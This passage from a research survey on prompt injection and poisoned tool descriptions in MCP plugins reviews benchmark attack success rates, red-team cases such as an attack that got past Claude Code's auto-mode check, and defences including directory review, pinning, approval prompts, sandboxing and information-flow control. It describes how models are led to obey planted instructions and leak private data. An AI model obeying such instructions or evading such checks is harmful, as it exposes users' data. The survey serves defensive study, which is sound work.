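| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the success rate at every size, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Size had no consistent effect. The 14-billion-parameter model was the most resistant of the four, and the largest was more resistant than the 32-billion one. The paper supports its claim about size by comparing the 8-billion and 32-billion models, two that fit it.

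Comparisons between models are also mixed. GPT-4o-mini followed the poisoned descriptions four times as often as the older GPT-3.5-turbo. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the test, followed them 34.3% of the time, about half as often as Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

Some weak models probably did well because they couldn't carry out the attack. It works only if the model remembers a rule from one tool's description, notices that the user's request triggers it, and then calls a different tool with the right arguments. The benchmark can't distinguish a model that loses track of the rule from one that distrusts it, but the very low refusal rates suggest that distrust was rare. The finding is therefore better read as a warning about models that gain ability without training against this attack than as evidence that smarter models are always easier to fool.

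### MCPSecBench and MCP Pitfall Lab

Two other benchmarks report rates for "tool poisoning", but they measure different things. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) varied the type of attack and the client, running 17 attacks 15 times each on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with default settings. Attacks by malicious servers succeeded 75% to 78% of the time on average, depending on the client.

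In this benchmark, tool poisoning means writing a description that fits the user's request so closely that the model chooses the malicious tool over an honest one. The description doesn't have to contain a hidden command. The attack succeeded every time in all three clients. This shows that the models had no good way to tell which of two similar tools to trust, but not that Claude Opus 4.5 would obey an order to read a private key.

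In the same benchmark, instructions hidden in a text file had a 0% success rate against GPT-4.1, but only because the model made errors such as using a wrong file path when it tried to follow them. Tool shadowing succeeded only 7% of the time in Cursor, which the researchers attribute to a limit on how many tools it runs in one turn. A test of data theft succeeded every time in all three clients when the user's request said that the tool needed a list of all available tools. Few real users would write that, and the responses varied without it.

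Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, used a stricter standard for a successful attack. They gave four older OpenAI models jobs involving email, documents and cryptocurrency. An attack counted only if the record of tool calls showed that the hostile text had caused a leak of protected data to the attacker or an unauthorized action. They ignored the model's own account of its actions because models can omit or misdescribe their calls.

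Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs. Poisoned descriptions had the lowest success rate, at 22.6%, compared with 34.5% for malicious servers and 38.7% for instructions hidden in images. Attacks that combined several steps or entry points succeeded less often than simple ones (27.3% versus 36.5%), probably because each extra step gives the attack another chance to fail.

| Benchmark | Aim of the malicious description | What counts as success | Average rate |
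|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox | Make the model misuse a legitimate tool | The model writes the harmful call | 36.5% |
| MCPSecBench | Make the model choose the malicious tool | The model picks that tool | 100% |
| MCP Pitfall Lab | Influence the choice of tool or its arguments | Data reaches the attacker, or an unauthorized action takes place | 22.6% |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks or the models. GPT-4o-mini had a rate of 61.8% in MCPTox and 25.0% for poisoned descriptions in MCP Pitfall Lab, but the two studies used different descriptions, tools and standards for success.

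Hao and Tan also tested whether changes to an honest server could reduce the damage when a model is fooled. They added lists of permitted destinations, checks on sensitive arguments, and fuller logs, which took an average of 27 lines of code. In small tests, the attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 0% for email and from 75% to 50% for cryptocurrency, but rose from 8.3% to 25% for documents. Hao and Tan attribute the increase to changes in the agent's behaviour that can't be predicted by checking the code.

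In another test, an image contained an attacker's address for an outgoing message. The original server sent the message to that address in all five runs. The improved server still read the image and sent a message in all five runs, but never to the attacker, and the model didn't need to recognize the attack for this to work.

### How developers train and protect models

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks. A typical example contains a user's request, a tool result with an instruction planted in it, and a correct answer that completes the request and ignores the instruction. StruQ, one of the methods tested against ContextLeak, trains a model to produce such answers. SecAlign pairs the correct answer with one that obeys the planted instruction, and trains the model to prefer the correct one.

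Training on a fixed set of examples mainly helps a model resist attacks the developer already knows about, so OpenAI uses an automated attacker named GPT-Red to find new ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. As the defending model gets better, the attacker has to find other attacks that work.

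This training makes a model less likely to follow an injection, but doesn't make it impossible. Database programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation and can only learn to treat some text differently.

Developers can also add a classifier, a separate model that checks text for injections before the assistant reads it or checks the assistant's tool calls before they run. They can update it without retraining the assistant, but attackers can look for wording that gets past it. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier, and the scanners tested on ContextLeak's descriptions missed nearly all of them.

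Yang and colleagues tested two added protections on 11 of their attacks. MCIP, which has a second model judge each tool call, stopped 17.9% of attempts on average. FAN, which mainly applies fixed rules, stopped 28.9%. MCIP stopped only 4.4% of the tool poisoning attempts, and FAN wasn't designed for them. MCIP also nearly doubled the cost of running the tests on Claude Desktop and quadrupled it on Cursor.

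Training a model to resist poisoned tool descriptions is harder than training it to resist hostile web pages. A model can learn to ignore nearly all instructions in a web page, but it has to follow a description's instructions about its own tool. Descriptions also sit in or near the system message, so training a model to give that message more authority than tool results could protect it from web pages but not from descriptions. The model would need to learn that a description may give instructions about its own tool but not about the user's other tools or private data. Even that rule would not stop a helper tool whose own arguments require too much information.

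### Results for models released in 2026

Attacks succeeded much less often in OpenAI's recent tests than in MCPTox. In figures updated on August 3, 2026, GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Its indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the related models Terra and Luna. TechRepublic points out that these figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in real use.

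*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The other 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, and if OpenAI used the same test for both Sol models, that rate fell by about a quarter from one to the next. Indirect attacks still succeeded far more often than direct ones, and they matter most for an assistant connected to a mailbox.

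In OpenAI's tests, an indirect attack arrives in material that a tool gives the model, such as an email, web page, file or tool response. The 2.87% figure is therefore relevant to a user whose email connector retrieves a stranger's message, but it is weak evidence about an attack in the currency converter's description.

Anthropic's results have also improved. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives a figure from that system card for injections in coding tasks, where the attacker could adapt and had 200 attempts at each scenario. The attack success rate was 0.41%, down from 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported a similar improvement in its mid-range line, from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

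The summary in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 groups these tests by type of work, such as coding or using a computer, and gives no separate rate for poisoned descriptions. The results are also a few versions old, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards to stop users from misusing it in biology and cybersecurity. Blocking a user's dangerous request is a different task from noticing that a request to forward an email didn't come from the user.

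Google's Gemini 4 Carbon seems very resistant, but not immune. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes a benchmark of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company calls it the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, and says it achieves the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in finding them, but even one successful attack shows that the model's low scores elsewhere don't mean it is immune.

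Lateos' *GPT-5 Nano Vulnerability test results you should know before deploying* (June 2026) is an independent test of 21 classes of injection, including poisoned MCP descriptions, with ten cases in each. GPT-5 Nano resisted simple attacks well but was susceptible to poisoned MCP descriptions. This fits the concern that resistance to one kind of injection may not carry over to another. But GPT-5 Nano is a small model, and ten cases per class are too few for a reliable rate. Even if all ten attacks had failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

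The newer models are both more capable and harder to attack, which seems to contradict the idea that greater ability makes a model easier to fool. Training appears to have more than offset any extra risk from greater ability when the attack comes through hostile content, but it is much less certain that it has done so for tool descriptions. The best evidence that it has comes from the earlier test of seven clients, where three clients running Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a poisoned adding tool, but that test used a nearly identical copy of a well-known example.

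### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is about 63%.

At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, an attacker would need 24 attempts for an even chance of success, and 100 attempts would give a chance of about 95%. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would be a large improvement, raising the number needed for an even chance to 693, but sending 693 emails costs very little. An attacker who poisons a tool description doesn't even have to send anything, because each user request that triggers it is another attempt.

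The calculation depends on the attempts being independent, and they often aren't. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 attacks and reports an average success rate of 1%. That could mean each attack works once in every 100 tries, or that one attack works every time and the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. But an attacker who tries each attack once is certain to find the one that works, and can then use it on everyone who has the same assistant.

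Results from MCPSecBench look more like the second case. Five of its attacks exploit the connection or the client's software rather than the model. The rest make up 34 combinations of attack and client, and in 21 of these the attack succeeded either in all 15 runs or in none. Some of the attacks that never succeeded failed because of technical errors, but those that did succeed often worked every time. The formula can therefore overstate the danger from an attacker who keeps sending the same text, and greatly understate it when the attacker learns from each failure.

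*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) discusses Claude Code's "Auto Mode", in which an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's approval. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code, which worked about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

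The 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios, which did not include Rehberger's attack, so they can't be treated as independent samples of what real attackers would do. If they could, the true success rate would almost certainly be below 0.5%. Rehberger's attack also didn't tell the model to do anything harmful, so learning to ignore hostile instructions wouldn't have helped a model resist it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in OpenAI's alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

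Users of the same assistant are exposed to the same weaknesses, so a new attack can affect many of them at once. But once someone reports the attack, the developer can often block it for everyone. In that case, the number of people harmed depends less on the published success rate than on how long the attack goes unnoticed.

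## Checks before installation and at the moment of approval

Several checks don't depend on the model's ability to resist an attack. Directory operators can refuse to list a malicious plugin, a scanner can flag it, and a client can detect that it has changed since the user approved it. If the plugin passes all these checks, the user may still be able to refuse a particular call.

### Directory review

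OpenAI lists plugins for ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex in one directory. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, developers must first verify their identity as a person or a business. OpenAI then scans the plugin's server and copies each tool's name, description, schema and other metadata into the submission. It may run further automated checks or review the plugin by hand.

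OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid most of the tricks researchers have demonstrated. Descriptions must not be written to obtain secrets, direct unauthorized transfers of data, or manipulate how the model uses another plugin's tools, so both of Invariant Labs' adding tools would break the rules. Tools must request as little information as possible and can't request the whole conversation or the user's precise location. These limits would exclude ContextLeak's tools and the location checker that collected addresses.

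Anthropic has similar rules. Its checklist for developers says the company rejects descriptions that interfere with other tools, contain hidden instructions, or send Claude to an outside source for instructions on how to behave. Its Software Directory Policy also bars plugins from extracting data from Claude's memory, chat history or uploaded files.

The review is fairly light. By default, Anthropic scans a new connector automatically and lists it with a "Community" label. It may later choose especially useful connectors for a closer review, in which staff test each tool and award a "Verified" label. Anthropic warns that verification "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. The most common reason for rejection is failing to state whether a tool only reads data or can also change it, which accounts for 30% of rejections, according to Anthropic's answers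 to developers' questions.

The official MCP registry lists servers for other directories to draw on. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that publishers must prove they control the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. This check makes it harder to impersonate a company, as the postmark-mcp attacker did, but a dishonest publisher can still pass it with their own domain. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

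| | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's directory | MCP registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Verified person or business | No proof of domain ownership needed | Proof of control over a GitHub account or domain |
| Security scan | Automated, sometimes with manual review | Automated, with tests of each tool for Verified connectors | Left to package registries and other directories |
| After listing | Regular scans of tool definitions | Ongoing reviews, but developers can change tools at any time | Maintainers remove malware and spam they learn of |

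Directory review is best suited to catching deceptive descriptions and excessive arguments, because a reviewer can see both in the tool's definition. It can't stop an honest plugin from passing on a stranger's text, and it offers little protection against malicious code on the plugin author's server. Even for descriptions, a rule works only if the reviewer recognizes a violation, and scanners rarely recognized one in ContextLeak's tools. Neither company's review documents give a detection rate. Users can also bypass review by adding a custom connector from its web address.

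### Scanners

Some scanners read a plugin's descriptions, some read its code, and others run it and watch what it does. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan checks tool descriptions and the client's settings for suspicious patterns and risky data flows between tools. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which also appeared in the MalTool comparison, uses a language model to inspect the settings and source code.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, tested both. They divided attacks into 12 categories by the part of the server that carries them. Three categories cover the server's public information, configuration and startup code. The other nine cover the metadata, code and output of three things a server can offer: tools, resources (data the client can add to the context) and prompts (ready-made requests the user can select).

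The researchers first built one malicious server for each category. They tested most of them in up to ten combinations of client and model, all from 2025 or earlier, with 15 attempts in each. Six servers succeeded every time. Five of the six did their harm through code or launch settings, so a more cautious model would not have helped.

The server with a poisoned tool description succeeded 89.3% of the time on average. With GPT-4o, the attack always worked in a client built with the fast-agent framework and never worked in Cursor. Giving the fast-agent client Cursor's system prompt cut GPT-4o's rate to 6.7%. The same prompt did little to protect the other models in Cursor, and the attack succeeded against them in at least 93% of attempts.

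To test scanners, the researchers generated 120 malicious servers, ten in each category, by combining parts from a small collection. Mcp-scan flagged four of them, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It was not designed to examine most of the other parts, so 4 out of 120 understates its performance, but it also missed at least six of the ten servers in the category that suited it best. AI-Infra-Guard reliably found malicious launch commands and code but was poor at detecting misleading text in tools' descriptions and outputs.

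Mcp-scan has to start a server to scan it, so any malicious startup code runs before the scan is complete. Each AI-Infra-Guard scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. That is inconvenient for a user who wants to try a plugin, but a directory the size of Claude's could scan all its 950 or so servers for under $500.

Running a plugin in isolation can reveal capabilities that reading it does not. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for signs that a tool can run commands, use files or contact the network. Without running anything, the scanner flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) from MCPTox. In a separate test, it missed all seven servers written in JavaScript because of limits in how it parsed that language, but running the servers exposed all seven. The scanner's warnings concern what a tool can do, and many legitimate tools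 need the same abilities.

Scanners can catch some poisoned descriptions and some malicious code in plugins that run on the user's machine. They can also flag an unusual tool argument, but they usually can't determine whether the developer has a good reason for it. A plugin that runs on its author's machine is much harder to check. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that analysing source code or registry entries can't show how a deployed server behaves. A scanner could call the server with test data, but the author could make it behave well until real users arrive. Scanning a web search tool before installation also can't detect hostile pages that the tool returns later.

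### Pinning a plugin to what the user approved

Pinning addresses changes made after approval. It usually relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from text or a file. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. A client could pin the currency converter as follows.

1. When the user approves the converter, the client calculates a hash of each tool's name, description and schema, and stores it with the plugin's version number.
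2. Whenever the client fetches the list of tools again, it recalculates the hashes.
3. If a hash or the version number has changed, the client blocks the tool, shows the user what is different and asks for approval again.

This would have interrupted Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack and Microsoft's invoice scenario, because both relied on a new description taking effect unnoticed. It does not protect users if the description was already malicious when they approved it.

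Pinning also fails if the converter runs on its author's machine and only the code changes. The client never receives the code, so it can hash only the definition, which stays the same. The version number doesn't help either, because the author's server can keep reporting the old one.

When a plugin is installed on the user's machine, the client can hash the package itself. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to a version before 1.0.16 would not have received the line of code that copied their mail. However, Zhao, Liu and colleagues note that a plugin's installation settings may make the client fetch the newest version every time it starts, which removes this protection.

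A pinned definition still limits what new code on a remote server can steal. The converter's approved schema has fields for an amount and two currency codes, so that is normally all its author receives. But pinning can't cover a tool's results, because they are supposed to vary, so the new code could put instructions there. Those instructions would reach the model just as text from a hostile web page does.

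OpenAI uses a form of pinning for its whole directory. It regularly fetches each server's tool definitions and compares them with the published ones. If a description has changed, users keep the old one until the new one passes automated checks. OpenAI then switches them to the new one without asking them. OpenAI tells developers that it retains the definition, "not a copy of your server implementation", and that changes to a server take effect before a scan can discover them.

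### What the July 2026 specification changed

The version of MCP released on July 28, 2026 makes pinning slightly easier but doesn't require it. Its main change is to make the protocol stateless, meaning each request carries all the information needed to handle it and no longer belongs to a session (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Under this change to the Model Context Protocol specification, a server must not offer different tools to different connections or change its list of tools as a side effect of another request. The list can still change over time and depend on the signed-in account. An honest server will therefore show a scanner the same tools it shows a user with the same permissions. A malicious server can ignore the rule, or recognize a reviewer's account and show it a harmless list.

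Servers should also return their tools in a consistent order, and must specify how long a client can reuse the list. These changes are meant to save time and computing costs, but a consistent order also makes two lists easier to compare. Servers that support change notifications should tell subscribed clients when the list changes. An attacker planning a rug pull has no reason to send a notification, so the client has to compare the lists itself. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* does not require authors to sign their descriptions or clients to ask for approval when a description changes.

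The new version also has a standard way for a tool to pause and ask the user for a missing detail or a confirmation. The database company Supabase intends to use it before running queries that would delete data. Developers can use this to add a safeguard, as Zapier did in 2023, but a thief can also use it to ask for information directly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues give the example of a restaurant booking tool that offers a free meal in a lottery and asks for the user's government ID number. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) reports that the new version prevents servers from sending the user questions unprompted, so they can ask only during a call.

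Removing sessions also means that a server may give the model an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, to pass back in later calls. Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker could use prompt injection to read or plant such an identifier. The specification calls for servers with a sign-in system to check the caller's authorization on every call, which would make a stolen identifier useless by itself. The warning therefore applies mainly to servers that skip this check or have no sign-in system.

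### Tool annotations

Annotations are labels that a plugin's author can attach to a tool to help the client decide how to treat it. Apart from a display title, MCP defines four annotations, all called hints.

| Hint | Question it answers | Answer assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Could its changes be destructive, such as deleting a file? | Yes |
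| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties, such as websites? | Yes |

A client might run a tool annotated as read-only without asking, but show a warning before running one annotated as destructive. However, whoever writes a malicious tool also writes its annotations, and can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

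During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), questioned how a client could use a hint that couldn't be trusted. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title. The MCP maintainers' post on annotations describes the outcome as a compromise in which each client decides how much weight to give the hints.

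Hosmer has the better argument on security. When a hint is missing, the client already assumes the most cautious answer, so a tool's author can use a hint only to make the client less careful. If the client ignores hints, the user sees some extra confirmation prompts for tools from honest authors. A client can reasonably use an untrusted title as a label, since a misleading title does less harm than a skipped confirmation.

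An accurate read-only hint can also give false reassurance, since Rehberger's attack through WebPilot and Zapier only read data. The openWorldHint is more useful here because it marks tools that deal with outside parties, such as web search. OpenAI requires developers to set this hint explicitly, along with the read-only and destructive hints. Anthropic requires every tool to carry the read-only or destructive hint, whichever applies, and notes that Claude can run read-only tools without asking each time.

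The maintainers' post lists five proposals for new annotations or related features. One, written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI, would describe how trustworthy and sensitive data is. Another covers labels for company policies and user interfaces, and the rest would mark unsafe output, secrets and trusted tools. None is among the changes in the July specification. They could help a client detect that an assistant has just read untrusted text and should be more careful about sending data out. They would still depend on honest labelling, and the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

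### What an approval prompt needs to show

Of these checks, only the approval prompt applies to the actual data in a call, so it can stop a theft caused by a stranger's web page, a poisoned description or an excessive argument. It can't stop malicious code that misuses a legitimate call, as postmark-mcp did.

An approval prompt is useful against the other three only if it shows the full arguments. The specification recommends showing them before a call to prevent exfiltration, but clients don't always do so, as Cursor's hidden arguments show. The prompt should also make the destination clear by giving the recipient's complete address for an email, or the name of whoever runs the server for a currency converter.

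The source of the request is harder to show. When the assistant asks to send an email, the user needs to know whether the request stems from their own message or from a web page. The client can't establish for certain which text influenced the model, but it has a record of what the model has read. It could show, for example, that the assistant opened an email from an unknown sender just before asking to send the hotel bill.

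Earlier calls matter too, because the step that completes a theft may look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval prompt that shows the arguments and the relevant policy, links the request to the agent's earlier actions, and states their combined consequence. The researchers compare it with a plain chronological log of the same facts to separate the effect of better organization from that of more information.

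### Approval by habit

Even a complete approval prompt works only if people read it. People stop paying close attention after approving many requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue."

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

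Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check used in auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so having both review every command would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own at risk, so they might have been less careful than they would be with their own files. The experiment also used obviously dangerous commands, whereas a poisoned description can produce a normal-looking email with one wrong address. A person would find that harder to notice, and the automated check possibly would too. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code got past auto mode more than half the time.

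*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of asking the user. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

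The group with rules blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions than the group that had to approve each action, by 20.1 percentage points, and than the automated reviewer, by 14.5 points. Participants with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group.

Based on these figures, the group with rules blocked about 40% of unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people asked to approve every action and 54% for the automated reviewer. The difference between 60% and 54% is too small to show which is better. People did far better here than in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because more than a third of the actions were unwanted and nobody had to answer more than 18 prompts. In real use, attacks are rare and prompts are numerous, which is closer to the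 conditions of Anthropic's experiment, where testers did badly. The unwanted actions in Yan's study also came from the assistant itself, so no attacker had tried to make them look reasonable.

Asking the user more often can help because only the user knows what they intended. An automated check may be unable to tell that the user's colleague doesn't use the address in the email. But each unnecessary question can make people less likely to read the next one, and may lead them to turn the questions off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

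People seem to think harder about some questions than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably disagreements about how to do the work, but they at least suggest that users read the plans. *Options, Not Clicks*, a 2026 paper on approvals in MCP, describes ConLeash, a system that asks fewer questions by reusing an approval, but only within set limits. If a user had approved an email to a colleague, the client would still ask before emailing the converter's author.

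In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who keep that default will no longer be asked to approve each action, so whether a suspicious email is sent will depend mainly on the automated check.

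## Limiting what connected tools can do together

Automated checks and the model itself will sometimes miss an attack, so other defences limit the harm that a deceived model can do. The simplest is to connect fewer plugins at once. If a currency converter isn't connected in the session where the assistant reads the user's mail, the converter's description can't affect how the assistant handles that mail.

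### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a way to decide which capabilities to combine. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A.** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B.** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change things or communicate externally.

The rule draws on the lethal trifecta, but C is broader than the trifecta's third capability because it includes changes as well as messages. C therefore covers the Chat with Code attack, which made private repositories public without sending the attacker anything. An agent that needs all three properties should start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

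Meta's example is an assistant that manages an inbox. The developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, or keep it away from real private data. A third option is to restrict the email it sends, either by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each new email before it goes out.

The user with four plugins has all three properties in one session. A session with only the read-only email connector would have A and B. The user could ask for the hotel bill's total there, then type it into a second session that has the converter. This keeps the mailbox away from the converter, but the user has to do the copying that the assistant was supposed to do. The second session also has to start without memories of the first, since persistent memory can carry private data between sessions, as Qu and colleagues point out.

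An agent can sometimes change its combination of properties during a session. For example, it could search the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens private files. An attacker's instructions may still be in its context, but it cannot send the files out.

The rule works only if someone classifies each plugin correctly. The converter, as advertised, has almost none of the three properties. A cautious user would classify any unknown plugin on a remote server as having both A and C, because its author writes text that the model reads and receives whatever the model sends. Connecting it alongside a mailbox would then break the rule.

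Read-only access prevents changes but not data theft, as Rehberger's attack showed. Only about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's server, according to Model Context Protocol's post on annotations.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other protections. A user may still approve a harmful action without reading it, and an injection can still put false information into the agent's answer.

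### Sandboxes and network limits

Choosing the assistant's tools carefully does not restrict what a plugin's own code can do. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) explains that the client's approval prompt doesn't limit which files a server on the user's machine can open. Running the server as a separate process doesn't limit its file access either, unless someone also sets sandbox rules.

A plugin can be dangerous even if its author is honest. The study examines tools that appear harmless but can return files they should not read. An attacker's text causes the model to put a particular value in one of the tool's arguments, and the tool returns the contents of a private file.

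*AgentBound* (2025) describes a system that runs each server in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and the network. Each server starts with no privileges and receives only those that its manifest lists as needed and the user grants.

In one example, an agent has a tool for reading files and another for fetching web pages. Hidden instructions tell it to send a file's contents to an attacker's website. The file tool can read only the project's code, and the fetching tool can contact only approved sites, such as the project's documentation site. The request to the attacker therefore fails, even though the model followed the instructions. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends similar limits and adds that a container should not inherit any of the user's credentials.

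A short list of approved sites suits a tool that reads documentation, but it would make a general web search nearly useless, because the search has to open unfamiliar pages. The user also can't sandbox a plugin that runs on its author's machine, and can control only what the assistant sends to it.

### A separate model for each plugin

A sandbox separates the plugins' code, but their descriptions and results still enter the same model context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates those too, by giving each plugin its own instance of the model, with its own context and memory. A central hub receives the user's requests and passes messages between plugins. The part of the hub that passes messages is ordinary code, so injected instructions cannot change what it does.

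Suppose the user asks the assistant to find a hotel bill and email the total to a colleague.

1. The hub's planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the installed plugins. It chooses the email connector and the workflow service.
2. With the user's permission, the hub gives the request to the email connector's model, which finds the bill.
3. That model has no tool for sending email, so it asks the hub for one.
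4. The hub returns the format that the request must follow, without revealing which plugin will handle it.
5. The email connector's model fills in the recipient and the total. The hub asks the user before passing this on to the workflow service's model.
6. The user also has to approve the email itself, because sending it is irreversible.

The model that reads the mail never receives the converter's description. A hostile email can still mislead that model, but the model can reach other plugins only through the hub. If the model requests something that wasn't in the hub's original plan, the permission prompt includes a warning.

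Wu and colleagues tested isolation with 1,598 attacks on GPT-4. Without it, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded against an otherwise similar assistant. With it, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, and all of those requests carried a warning. This is evidence that the warnings appear when they should, but the researchers did not test whether real users would heed them and refuse.

On tasks that used plugins, IsolateGPT gave the right final answer as often as the ordinary assistant, but it was slower. About three quarters of the requests took less than 30% longer. Tasks with several plugins took 65 seconds on average instead of 30, and those where plugins had to work together took 49 seconds instead of 25. In a sample of the requests, running the models cost 85% more. The prototype was not optimized for speed, but the times also exclude any delay while a person reads a permission request, because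 the researchers approved these automatically.

Isolation can also make an assistant less convenient. In one test, a user told a health plugin about recent heart surgery, then asked to book a flight. The travel plugin's description called for any personal information already on record. The ordinary assistant included the surgery in the flight booking. IsolateGPT asked the user's permission before sharing anything, and when the user refused, the travel plugin had to ask for the passenger's details again.

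Wu and colleagues don't try to prevent attacks that stay within a single plugin. If a plugin can both read and send mail, an attacker can send an email that instructs the plugin's model to forward other messages. This attack doesn't require the hub to connect two plugins, so the main protection left is the user's approval of the outgoing email.

### Fixed plans and labelled data

IsolateGPT leaves many decisions about sharing data to the user. Information-flow control instead uses rules to make these decisions. It labels data, keeps the labels attached as the data moves between tools, and checks them before each tool call.

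CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) combines this with a plan that untrusted text can't change. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and where each result should go.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.
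3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, such as the total in an email, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools, and its answer goes to the interpreter, not to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each call, a policy written as code examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and either allows or refuses the call.

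A hostile email can't add a step to the plan, because the plan exists before the assistant opens the email. It can still corrupt the data that a step uses. If the plan is to find Bob's address in some messages and write to him, one of those messages could give the attacker's address as Bob's. The labels can prevent this by showing that the address came from an untrusted message, so that a policy can refuse to use it as a recipient.

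*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system developed by Microsoft researchers. The model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary assistant, but the system replaces untrusted results with variable names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the contents, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an attacker's instructions, so a policy may let the main model see it.

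FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and also records who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. Text that combines several sources keeps only the readers they have in common. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, the permitted readers of a summary of both are

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

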